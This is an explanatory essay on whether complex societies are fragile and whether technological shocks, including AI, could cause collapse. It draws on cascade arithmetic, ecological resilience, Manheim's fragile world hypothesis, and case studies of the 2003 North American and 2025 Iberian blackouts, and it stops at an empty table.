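# The Fragility of Complex Societies and Whether Technological Shocks, Including AI, Can Cause Collapse

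## What fragility, cascade and collapse mean

In a complex society, most people depend on strangers, machines and institutions for nearly everything they need. Food comes from other regions, wages come through banks, and both depend on electricity. Ecologists, engineers, economists and archaeologists have all studied why the same sort of fault in such systems sometimes stays small and sometimes spreads. A society is fragile to the extent that a modest fault can lead to losses far greater than the direct damage.

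Could a new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), cause a modern society to collapse rather than just disrupt it? Some researchers think that technological progress generally makes societies more fragile. This is called the fragile world hypothesis. To test such claims, we need terms with fixed meanings, and a railway is an everyday example that can illustrate most of them.

A *shock* is a sudden change from outside a system that stops or strains part of it, such as a tree falling across a railway track. A *buffer* is spare capacity, stock, time or money that absorbs a shock before it spreads, such as the spare minutes in a railway timetable. When those minutes run out, a late train holds up another train waiting for its driver, which then blocks a platform that a third train needs. This is a *cascade*, a chain of failures in which each failure causes others. In a *common-mode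 failure*, many units fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw, as when a door fault stops every train of one model on the same morning. This may look the same to a passenger, but spare minutes in the timetable don't help because no train has delayed another.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that the failure of one part disables the whole system or a large share of it. A railway has high systemic risk if every line passes through one junction. Legal usage is looser. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, which largely ignores cascades that nobody could predict. *Resilience* is the ability to keep essential functions going through a shock and to recover afterwards. A resilient railway runs a reduced service during a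 storm, with buses replacing some trains, and returns to the full timetable soon after.

### Normal accidents

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that condenses his 1984 book, the sociologist Charles Perrow traced one kind of disaster to two properties of a system. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot directly see. The second is *tight coupling*, in which parts are connected with so little slack that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can act. The steps of a tightly coupled process cannot be delayed or reordered, and substitutes are available only where designers have provided them.

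Perrow's examples show why he needed both properties. A dam is tightly coupled, so one broken part may bring down the rest, but the people in charge can understand what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant combines the two properties. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse. More than half of the reactor core melted, and Perrow credits the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with saving the rest.

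Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. His theory is narrower than its fame suggests. It excludes the *Challenger* space shuttle, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, all of which he blamed on large, avoidable mistakes. Bhopal, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, also led him to argue that catastrophes are hard to produce. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, but none became a comparable disaster because other conditions, such as the right wind or a crowded neighbourhood without warning, were missing. Perrow also observed that most systems that start out complex and tightly coupled loosen over time, as air traffic control did.

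A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level can keep dangerous systems safe. Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal and, according to Perrow, found High Reliability Theory inadequate. That conclusion seems a little hasty, since none of those incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

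Writers on AI have taken up Perrow's argument. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for classifiers, treats failure as something a system's design already makes possible, and warns against mistaking better performance for safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) combines Perrow's claim with the idea that organisations break a safety rule, see no disaster, and come to regard the breach as normal. The two ideas fit together less well than they seem to. The second comes from a study of *Challenger*, which Perrow did not count as a normal accident. Discipline can correct a drift in habits, but a structural flaw calls for looser coupling, simpler design or, as Perrow argued for the most dangerous systems, abandonment.

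### Two kinds of resilience

Looser coupling helps a system survive, but survival can mean two things. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) distinguished stability, a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, from resilience, its ability to absorb change and persist. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) renamed them engineering resilience, which is resistance to disturbance and speed of return, and ecological resilience, which is the amount of disturbance a system can take before it flips into a different way of working.

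The forests of eastern Canada have a great deal of ecological resilience and little of the other kind. The spruce budworm, an insect that is very rare in most years, has broken out there six times since the early 1700s. Each outbreak requires mature stands of fir and a run of dry years, and it kills most of the mature fir. But it spares the spruce and birch that the fir would otherwise crowd out, and young fir grows back. Holling (1973) described the forest as highly unstable and, because of that instability, enormously resilient.

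A system can therefore look steady while becoming more fragile. In the 1950s and 1960s foresters sprayed the budworm with insecticide. The trees lived and the pulp mills expanded, but the forest became more vulnerable to an outbreak worse than any before. Holling found the same pattern in African grassland grazed by cattle. Constant moderate grazing favoured productive grasses over deep-rooted ones. Yields rose, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could then turn the land to shrub. Engineers call such systems *robust yet fragile*, meaning that they can withstand the usual shocks but are vulnerable to rare or unforeseen ones.

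Holling raised an objection to his own thesis. Warm-blooded animals hold their temperature almost constant, but this narrows the range of internal temperatures they can survive to about 20 degrees, compared with about 40 for land animals that do not regulate theirs. Birds and mammals flourish anyway, so tight control of one variable makes that part of a system less resilient but does not necessarily cause the whole system to fail.

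Ecologists have since applied the idea to human systems. The US Geological Survey's *Ecological resilience* (2016) gives the example of a thriving city that shifts into a poverty trap, and adds that such shifts are hard to predict. The analogy has limits because people, unlike budworms, can anticipate problems and change the rules. But it helps distinguish how quickly a society returns to normal after a shock from whether its essential functions survive, perhaps in another form. The two are easy to confuse, but a country can be slow to return to normal even when its essential functions have survived.

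### The arithmetic of a cascade

How far a failure spreads depends mostly on the *branching number* R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections. On average, one failure causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on, so the expected total, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … If R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − R).

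| R | Average failures per initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Damage grows much faster as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it only slightly, but raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten.

At R = 1 the sum no longer has a finite value. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, by the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2024), explains that every cascade still stops eventually and most are small, but large ones are no longer vanishingly rare. The probability of a cascade of size S falls only as S to the power −3/2, so cascades of at least 10,000 failures are only about ten times rarer than cascades of at least 100. The average size is infinite. Above R = 1, a single failure has some chance of setting off a cascade that runs until nothing is left to fail. But the failures may also die out early, so a system can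 stay above the threshold for a while and look healthy.

Buffers help determine which side of the threshold a system is on. In a simple model that Bouchaud cites, each task must wait for others to finish. It starts late by the longest delay among those tasks, minus a time buffer, plus any new delay of its own. The network recovers on its own if the buffer is above a critical size, but delays accumulate without limit if it is below. Managers who trim the buffer see only small disruptions until they cross the critical size, so each cut makes the next seem justified.

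*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) measured R on a real power grid, using 14 years of records from a North American utility. The researchers grouped 10,942 automatic line outages into cascades by timing. A gap of an hour or more marked a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute marked a new step within one. R was 0.28, and 84% of the cascades stopped at the first step. The total number of outages was 1.38 times the 7,911 initial ones, which matches 1/(1 − 0.28) to within rounding. This match doesn't test the formula, because R is calculated from the same totals. When the researchers gave the outages random times, R fell to 0.08, so most of the spread was not coincidence.

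The average hides a rise in the rate of spread as a cascade continues. Each initial outage led to only 0.17 outages in the next step, but each of those led to 0.37, and each of those to 0.55. Failures may weaken the grid as they accumulate. Part of the rise may also reflect selection, if the cascades that last are the ones that began in bad conditions. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, found an R of 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in weather-related ones. They caution that a storm can knock down several lines independently within the hour, which their method would record as spread. Some of the weather-related figure is therefore common-mode failure, in which lines fail from a shared cause, though the distinction may hardly matter to an operator during a storm. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf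 distribution and cascading propagation metric*, put the chance that a cascade reaches ten steps or more at 0.4% without storms and 3.7% during them.

Economic estimates are higher. Bouchaud reports values of 0.88 to 0.95 for how strongly one firm's price rise prompts others, and about 0.8 or more for feedback in financial markets, which is enough to amplify price swings at least fivefold. These estimates come from fitting models to data, and they describe price changes rather than failures. Bouchaud leaves open why the values are so close to 1.

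No comparable figure exists for a whole society, and it is unclear what would count as one failure. Adding up separate estimates for each system would probably give too low a figure. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found that a simulated grid was closer to the critical point when the links between different kinds of outage were included. Power, payments and transport depend on each other in a similar way.

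### From outage to collapse

A failure with a high R spreads widely but may not last, and a severe but brief disruption is not a collapse. The scale below therefore uses both duration and depth. "Essential functions" here means the supply of food, water, power and medical care, as well as payments, public order and working government.

| Step | How long the loss lasts | Share of essential functions lost |
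|---|---|---|
| Outage | Hours to weeks | Any share, even most of them, but they return largely intact |
| Crisis | Months to about three years | Up to about a fifth |
| Breakdown of a state or economy | About three to twenty years | About a fifth to a half |
| Collapse | More than twenty years | More than half |

The cut-offs are rough conventions. Nobody measures "essential functions" as a single number, and a fall in economic output is often the only substitute. An event has to meet both tests to count at a given step, so a blackout that stops nearly everything for a day still counts as an outage.

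Scholars disagree about what counts as collapse. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter, in a 1988 book quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, defined it as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". In a longer passage reproduced in doc.surf's *societal collapse*, he required the loss to take no more than a few decades and classed slower or milder losses as decline. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* objects that definitions of this type would include the end of the colonial empires, which most people welcomed. It proposes defining collapse instead as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs.

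That objection is a good one, so *collapse* here means a rapid, large and lasting loss of both institutions and essential services. If a government falls while hospitals and bakeries stay open, only the state has broken down. Such a breakdown becomes a collapse only if something prevents repair for a generation, much as shrubs keep grass from growing back.

### Three roles for a technology

A technology can contribute to any of this in three ways: it can deliver the shock, reduce the buffers, or speed the spread of failures. These can differ greatly in effect. If ten things fail at once in a system where R is 0.5, the expected total is 20 failures. A technology that doubles the shock raises the total to 40. One that instead raises R to 0.9, by using up slack or adding connections, raises it to 100.

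AI could play each role. Kolt and colleagues imagine a faulty AI controller at a wastewater plant that releases untreated sewage, which is a plain shock. A firm that dismisses trained staff once software does their work thins a buffer, though its accounts will show only a saving. Kolt and colleagues say failures could spread through foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many different products run. A small defect in one can appear in all of those products at once, which is common-mode failure. Autonomous AI agents in financial markets or essential services could also spread failures in ways that are hard to predict. They expect much less danger from AI systems that work in closed settings with few connections.

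The roles can also combine. One of their examples is an AI system that runs the water supply for the data centres that AI systems depend on. A fault in that system would be the shock and could also disable the tools people would use to contain it.

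## The argument that technological progress makes society more fragile

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

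Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing harm, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

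A year later, David Manheim argued in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that technology could be dangerous even if the urn held no black balls. Useful inventions build on one another, so each one adds to what people depend on. Manheim pictures civilisation as a robot exploring a landscape for rewards. Besides stepping into a hidden trap, as in Bostrom's version, the robot may dig until the mine caves in. Manheim hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

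The two hypotheses call for different remedies. Bostrom mainly proposes much stronger preventive policing and global governance, because a black-ball technology does harm only when someone uses it. Manheim agrees that governance would help, but he thinks surveillance would do little against a danger that well-meaning people create by improving their farms and factories. He would rather fund technologies that add resilience and have people think more about what happens when a new system fails.

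### Manheim's conditions

Manheim's main example is a farm. A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. Losing any of them could eventually stop the work, but neighbours could help or lend a horse, and one farm's problems were usually unrelated to the next's. A modern farm depends on satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers. If the servers go down, a corn grower may be unable to run the irrigation, and a dairy farmer may lose track of how much feed to order. Manheim does not think this risk is critical yet.

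Manheim makes three assumptions about single systems, and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. New technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one essential system, such as food, communications or transport. Economic growth must not make spare capacity almost free. And weaknesses must remain hard to find, so that some failures come as a surprise. Manheim gives the most weight to this third assumption. Engineers know that computer parts often fail, for example, so they can protect data cheaply by storing it on several disks.

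Fragile systems alone do not bring down a society, so Manheim adds three preconditions for collapse:

- People cannot return to simpler methods, because the old equipment has gone and the workers who knew how to use it have left.
- Failures are rare enough that builders keep adding complexity well past the point where they could maintain or replace the system.
- Failures either spread from one system to the next or strike many systems at once.

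There is some evidence for each. On shared causes, Manheim cites a study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms in which 12% to 13% of a firm's direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain. A shared method can also be a shared cause of failure. The Spectre security flaw affected every processor that used a common technique for speeding up calculations, regardless of manufacturer.

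The point about rare failures is the most original part of the argument. Owners soon repair or abandon a system that breaks every month, but if it breaks once in thirty years, they may build four or five more layers on top of it before the fault appears. By then, the last version without the fault is obsolete. Moderate spending on safety can therefore backfire, because it prevents many of the small failures that would have served as warnings, and the failures that still happen strike larger and more closely connected systems. The foresters who sprayed the budworm had much the same problem.

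Manheim argues that firms spend too little on resilience because it is a public good, meaning that much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Suppose a backup costs a firm $2 million a year and would prevent a failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The failure would cost the firm $100 million and everyone else $900 million. The backup would save the firm an average of only $1 million a year, so it isn't worth buying for the firm, even though it would save society as a whole $10 million a year. Bankruptcy also limits how much a firm can lose, however much damage its failure does to others.

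These conditions are plausible, but the examples show only that each can occur. Manheim describes them as a confluence of uncertain claims. If each of the six were 80% likely and they were independent, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a rich society with good tools for finding faults would avoid several of them at once.

### The arithmetic of many parts

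Manheim's simplest model is a system of N parts that needs every one of them. If part *i* fails with probability F*ᵢ*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − ∏(1 − F*ᵢ*)

where ∏ means multiplying together the chances that each part works. Take a thousand parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all of them work is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37%, so the chance of some failure is 63%.

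| A thousand essential parts | Chance of losing at least one function in a year |
|---|---|
| No backups | 63% |
| A backup for each part, failing independently | 0.1% |
| The same backups, but 5% of failures hit both copies | 5% |

In a system that needs a thousand parts, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing, independent backups greatly reduce the risk. The chance that both copies fail is one in a million for each part, or about one in a thousand for the whole system. But if 5% of failures disable both copies, each part has a one in 20,000 chance of failing that way, which raises the risk for the whole system to about 5%. A third copy of the same design would hardly help, because whatever disables two will usually disable the third. A backup of a different design that shared only 1% of failures would cut the system's risk to about 1%.

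Running a second copy of a program as a backup typically brings no benefit, Manheim notes, because both copies contain the same bugs. Engineers can have separate teams write separate versions, but few do. Good programming practice is instead to merge pieces of code that do the same job. This leaves fewer bugs, but each remaining bug can affect more of the system.

The formula also explains the near-certainty in Manheim's hypothesis. With 5,000 parts instead of 1,000, each still with a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is over 99%. But the failure rate need not stay the same. If engineers make each part ten times more reliable whenever the number of parts grows tenfold, the total risk stays about the same. The risk therefore depends on whether reliability and backups keep up with the number of essential parts, and Manheim has no measurements of this. His formula also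 counts the loss of any one function, which would usually cause only an outage.

### May's stability condition

This formula ignores how parts of a system affect each other. In 1972 Robert May showed mathematically that ecosystems with more species and more links between them are less stable if the links are random. Until about 1970, most ecologists had believed that more species and links made ecosystems more stable.

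May imagined S species. Any one affects any other with probability C, and the strength of the effect is a random number that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Each species also limits its own growth with a strength of 1. May then asked whether the system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. The answer lies in the eigenvalues of the table of effects, which are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or fade. In a large random system they fill a disc centred on −1 with a radius of σ√(SC). If the radius is below 1, all the rates are negative and every disturbance dies away. The condition for stability is therefore

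σ√(SC) < 1

*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) gives an example in which σ, which measures the strength of the links between species, is 0.5 and each species affects a tenth of the others. The system reaches its stability limit at 40 species, because 0.5 × √(40 × 0.1) = 1. Doubling the density of links would lower the limit to 20 species, and doubling their strength would lower it to 10.

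The kind of link matters at least as much. When Allesina and Tang made every interaction one between predator and prey, the limit rose to about 300 species, because more prey means more predators, which bring the prey back down. With a random mixture of competitors and mutualists (species that benefit each other), the limit fell to 15. Allesina and Tang note that their criteria apply to any system of differential equations at equilibrium, not just to ecosystems. Firms that rely on each other for supplies and sales look more like mutualists than like predators and prey, which suggests that economies may be closer to the less stable case, though firms can change suppliers in a way that a bee or a flower cannot.

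*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes an attempt to apply May's reasoning to networks of firms. In the model, a network tends to become dysfunctional as it grows, as its firms become more unequal, or as inputs become harder to substitute. Close to that point, a small shock can set off a wave of bankruptcies. Bouchaud calls such models plausible scenarios but says there is "no smoking gun" showing that they describe real economies.

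The standard reply to May is that real systems are not random. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (*No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, 2016) analysed 116 food webs from seas, fresh water and land. They found no relationship between stability and the number of species, the density of links or the variation in link strength. Real webs had many weak links and few strong ones, and predators' effects on prey tended to offset prey's effects on predators. When the researchers replaced the real pattern of strengths with a normal distribution, May's relationship reappeared, and complexity explained 64% of the variation in stability. The webs were small, with 6 to 54 species, and the test covered only small disturbances. Allesina and Tang had found that weak links make model predator-prey webs less stable, so ecologists have not settled which features make real webs stable.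 *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) shows that even some random systems become more stable as they grow.

So there is no general law that complexity causes instability. But May's result shows that as links multiply, something has to compensate, such as weaker links or feedback that corrects disturbances. Ecosystems have had a very long time to acquire these features, and those without them have not survived. Manheim adds that several different species can often do the same job in an ecosystem, while engineers usually install one system and a nearly identical backup. He concludes that people should not expect a technical system to be resilient unless someone designed it to be.

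### Designs that fit the expected dangers

Careful design can bring its own kind of fragility. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses the example of a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on the grid, more often in some places than others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left, on average, after a spark.

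If the owner plants at random, more trees help only up to a point, beyond which most of them join into a single cluster and one spark can burn nearly all of them. A careful owner leaves lines of empty squares as firebreaks, mostly where sparks usually fall. On average, more than 90% of the squares still have trees after a spark. The average fire is also much smaller than in a random forest, even though there are more trees to burn.

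But this forest has two new weaknesses. One tree in the wrong place lets a fire through a firebreak. And if sparks start to fall evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because the biggest unbroken blocks of trees stand where sparks used to be rare. Carlson and Doyle call this condition highly optimized tolerance. A system can become robust yet fragile in this way without anyone being careless. They suggest stopping short of the maximum, with fewer trees and more gaps. They also warn that the model has very little to do with real forestry, though they see the same features in power grids and computer networks.

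The forest example shows how efficiency produces hidden weaknesses, a mechanism that Manheim only sketches. It also shows why people accept the trade-off, because the optimised forest does better on every ordinary day. Whether it does better over a century depends on how often the pattern of sparks changes, and new technology can change the corresponding pattern of shocks to a society.

### From fragile systems to global catastrophe

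Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, place these ideas in a wider framework. By global catastrophe they mean a loss of life on the scale of a tenth of humanity or more. They complain that researchers have often treated a list of hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and advanced AI, as if it were a list of risks. They divide the risk into four elements instead:

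- A hazard is the event or process that could start a catastrophe, roughly what an engineer would call a shock.
- Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how bad the catastrophe will be for a given hazard.
- Amplification is the process by which the harm grows beyond the direct damage. In March 2021 a single ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.
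- Latent risk is dormant until conditions change. If people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a sudden stop would cause very rapid warming.

Losing older, simpler methods is also a risk, though it does no harm until somebody needs them. After a collapse, survivors might struggle to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels.

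Arnscheidt and colleagues see signs that vulnerability is increasing, and name three trends behind it. The world is more connected, with air passengers rising from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. It is less diverse, as food production relies increasingly on a few grains, companies and countries. And people rely more on technologies that no individual fully understands. To explain the effect of connection, they borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Connection can therefore make small accidents rarer while increasing the risk of a very large one.

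The framework helps sort out claims, but it is not separate evidence for Manheim's, because it contains no new data and relies on Manheim for the point that complexity is often irreversible. Arnscheidt and colleagues also acknowledge that talk of a "global system" can hide the responsibility of particular companies and governments.

### How well the hypothesis holds up

"Almost certain eventually" is a weaker claim than it sounds. If the chance of collapse is 1% a year, it reaches about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. If it is 0.01% a year, it reaches 0.1% over a decade and takes about 10,000 years to reach 63%. Both risks approach certainty, but a government would treat them very differently, and Manheim's argument does not distinguish between them. A lasting risk also does not always add up to certainty. A risk that started at 1% a year and halved every decade would never total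 more than about 18%.

Manheim's economic argument is sound as far as it goes, but it predicts that people will spend too little on resilience, not that they will spend nothing. As he notes, computer networks survive the loss of individual machines because engineers designed them to. Civil aviation is a stronger counterexample, because its failures became rare without the hidden build-up he describes. According to *The Aviation Paradox*, manufacturers and regulators achieved this by studying the service record of one basic airframe design and departing from it as little as possible. The lessons apply only to that design, so anyone building a fundamentally different aircraft, such as Concorde, has to start almost from the beginning. Aviation's record is therefore much less reassuring for technologies that change every few months than for those that change slowly.

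Long-run data on disasters seem to contradict the hypothesis. Gresser (2023), in *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century*, reports Our World in Data's figures for average yearly deaths. The fall is even steeper per capita.

| Period | Deaths per year | World population | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 524,000 | 2 billion | 262 |
| 1970s | 99,000 | 4 billion | 25 |
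| 2020s (first years only) | 13,000 | 8 billion | 1.6 |

Pielke, in *Global Disasters*, attributes the fall in disaster deaths to better warnings, preparation and infrastructure, all of which depend on technology. Poor records are unlikely to explain the fall. Human Progress' *late 20th century natural disaster increase mostly due to improved reporting* quotes Our World in Data's finding that the apparent rise in the number of disasters since the 1970s comes mostly from better recording. If the early records also missed deaths, the true fall is larger than the recorded one.

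These figures are strong evidence that richer and more complex societies cope better with floods, storms and droughts, but weaker evidence about collapse. Such dangers are familiar, and a society could handle them well while remaining vulnerable to unexpected ones, just as an optimised forest loses few trees to sparks that fall where its owner expected. The figures also leave out epidemics, which air travel can spread around the world, and a century of data is too short to show how often rarer events occur. Still, the hypothesis of growing fragility would be more plausible if deaths had risen.

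Data on economic output are less helpful. Bouchaud notes that US output has grown by an average of about 3% a year since 1950, with typical swings of 2.5 percentage points. He thinks the swings are too large for outside shocks to explain, but one figure for the whole period cannot show whether they have grown. Growth became steadier from the mid-1980s, in a period known as the Great Moderation, but the 2008 crisis followed. The economist Olivier Blanchard, whom Bouchaud quotes, later admitted that economists had been much closer to "dark corners" than they had thought. A long period of steady growth may therefore mean either that the system is robust or that nothing has tested it recently.

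Fragile systems may not always give warning before they change abruptly. In *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, Crutchfield (2020) agrees with Manheim that complexity inevitably creates hidden fragility, but expects a system to fluctuate more as it nears a change. Bouchaud describes a case without any warning, in which a restaurant's popularity keeps customers coming as the owner raises the price. The most profitable price is just below the point where another small increase would empty the restaurant permanently. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that warning signals have so far often worked better in hindsight than in prediction. Manheim's assumption that weaknesses are hard to find therefore looks fairly safe for now.

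### What AI could change

AI could strengthen several of Manheim's conditions. He argues that people make up for much of the fragility of machines because they can improvise and share information. The person who arrived late at Three Mile Island and saved the rest of the core is an example. Manheim also cites Richard Danzig's argument that automation pushes people out of the loop, and that competition leaves organisations little choice but to automate. When those people leave, their skills are lost, which makes it harder to return to simpler methods. An AI system could keep a record of those methods, but only for as long as it was running. AI may also help managers run systems closer to their maximum output, leaving less slack to stop a failure from spreading.

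Technological progress could increase or reduce the surplus available for making society robust. Manheim mentions Eric Drexler's scenario, in which resources become so abundant that robustness is easy to provide. He contrasts it with Robin Hanson's, in which software copies of human minds compete so fiercely that no surplus remains.

AI could weaken the hypothesis most by finding faults. If it finds them faster than programmers add new ones, fewer failures will come as a surprise. Manheim also sees promise in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program does what its specification requires. They could lower the failure rate of each part and limit how far failures spread. Engineers at a waterworks might prove, for instance, that no fault in the billing software can stop the pumps. But a proof depends on its specification, so it will not cover a flood in the control room if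 the engineers forgot to consider one.

Removing only some faults carries the same risk that Manheim sees in moderate spending on safety. If AI removes nine in ten faults and leaves the obscure ones, failures become rarer, so owners trust their systems more and connect more things to them. If they connect ten times as many parts, the formula gives the same chance of some failure as before AI removed the faults, but each failure now affects a larger system that fewer people know how to run by hand.

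## Electricity blackouts in 2003 and 2025

Power grids are one of the best tests of the argument about hidden fragility because their parts are tightly coupled, almost everything else depends on them, and investigators can reconstruct a large failure to the second.

### How a grid failure spreads

Electricity takes every available path, so when one line fails, its load shifts at once to the others. Suppose four parallel lines each carry 70 units and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other three share the 280 units, or about 93 each, which is within their limit. If a second fails before anyone acts, the last two have to carry 140 each, and both fail.

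Operators therefore follow a rule called N−1, which requires that the grid always be able to survive the loss of any single component. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to make the grid ready for the next. In the example, they would have to cut the flow from 280 units to 200 by disconnecting some customers or bringing in power from another direction. The margin can disappear without any visible sign, since the grid survives the loss of one line when each carries 75 units but not when each carries 76.

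Most disconnections are automatic. Relays measure the current and voltage on a line and open a switch within a fraction of a second if the readings suggest a short circuit. Generators have similar protection, and also disconnect if the grid's frequency strays too far from normal, which happens when supply and demand don't match. Each disconnection protects a piece of equipment but leaves the remaining lines and generators carrying more load. The last defence is load shedding, cutting off some customers so that others keep power.

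A Czech failure described in ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) began in much the same way as the example. A broken wire put a 400-kilovolt (kV) line out of action. A couple of minutes later generation in one area fell unexpectedly, and other lines began to overload. (ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators.)

### North America, 14 August 2003

At 15:05 on August 14, 2003, the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). About an hour later, failures there blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

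The people in charge could not see the trouble coming because their monitoring tools were not working properly. At 14:14 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The main server failed at 14:41. Its programs, including the stalled one, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Manheim sees this weakness in backups that run the same software. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. Meanwhile, an analyst at the regional coordinator had turned off the automatic trigger for a monitoring tool to correct an error, forgotten to turn it back on, and gone to lunch.

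Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated loads, respectively. Neglected trees were a shared cause, so the blackout began partly as a common-mode failure, although each loss also put more load on the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about the lines, but FirstEnergy's operators had no matching alarms and doubted the reports. At 15:42 the operator of a nearby nuclear plant warned them that the plant might not be able to keep running much longer.

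Power then shifted onto smaller lines, sixteen of which eventually failed. At 16:05:57 another main line, Sammis–Star, disconnected while carrying more than 120% of its rated load. The line had not short-circuited, but its relay measured high current and low voltage and could not distinguish a heavy overload from a distant short circuit. Relays on many other lines reacted the same way, which made the cascade too fast for anyone to stop. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

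The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 22% of the area's demand, but only 2.4% of the demand later lost across the whole region. FirstEnergy had procedures for cutting off demand, known as load shedding, but its staff did not know they needed to use them.

The cascade stopped for several reasons. The swings in voltage and current weakened with distance, and dense networks of high-voltage lines to the south and west absorbed them. Earlier disconnections had spread the blackout, but when the Northeast then split off from the rest of the eastern grid, power could no longer surge across the boundary. Within the separated area, most of New England kept its electricity because it had enough generation to match demand after some load shedding.

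### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe to spread through excessive voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Producing more reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing more lowers it. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded lines produce it, so voltages tend to rise when lines carry little power.

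At 12:03 pm, faulty controls at a solar plant caused power to oscillate across the grid. In a second oscillation, at 12:19, the grid in Iberia oscillated in opposition to the grid in eastern Europe. As at Three Mile Island, staff who followed their training helped create the next problem. Operators used an agreed procedure, reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. The oscillations died down, but the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose.

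Several defences against high voltage were weak at the same time. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional plants provided less voltage control than the rules required. Operators had to manually switch on reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* points out that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, which left almost no margin.

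The end came quickly:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
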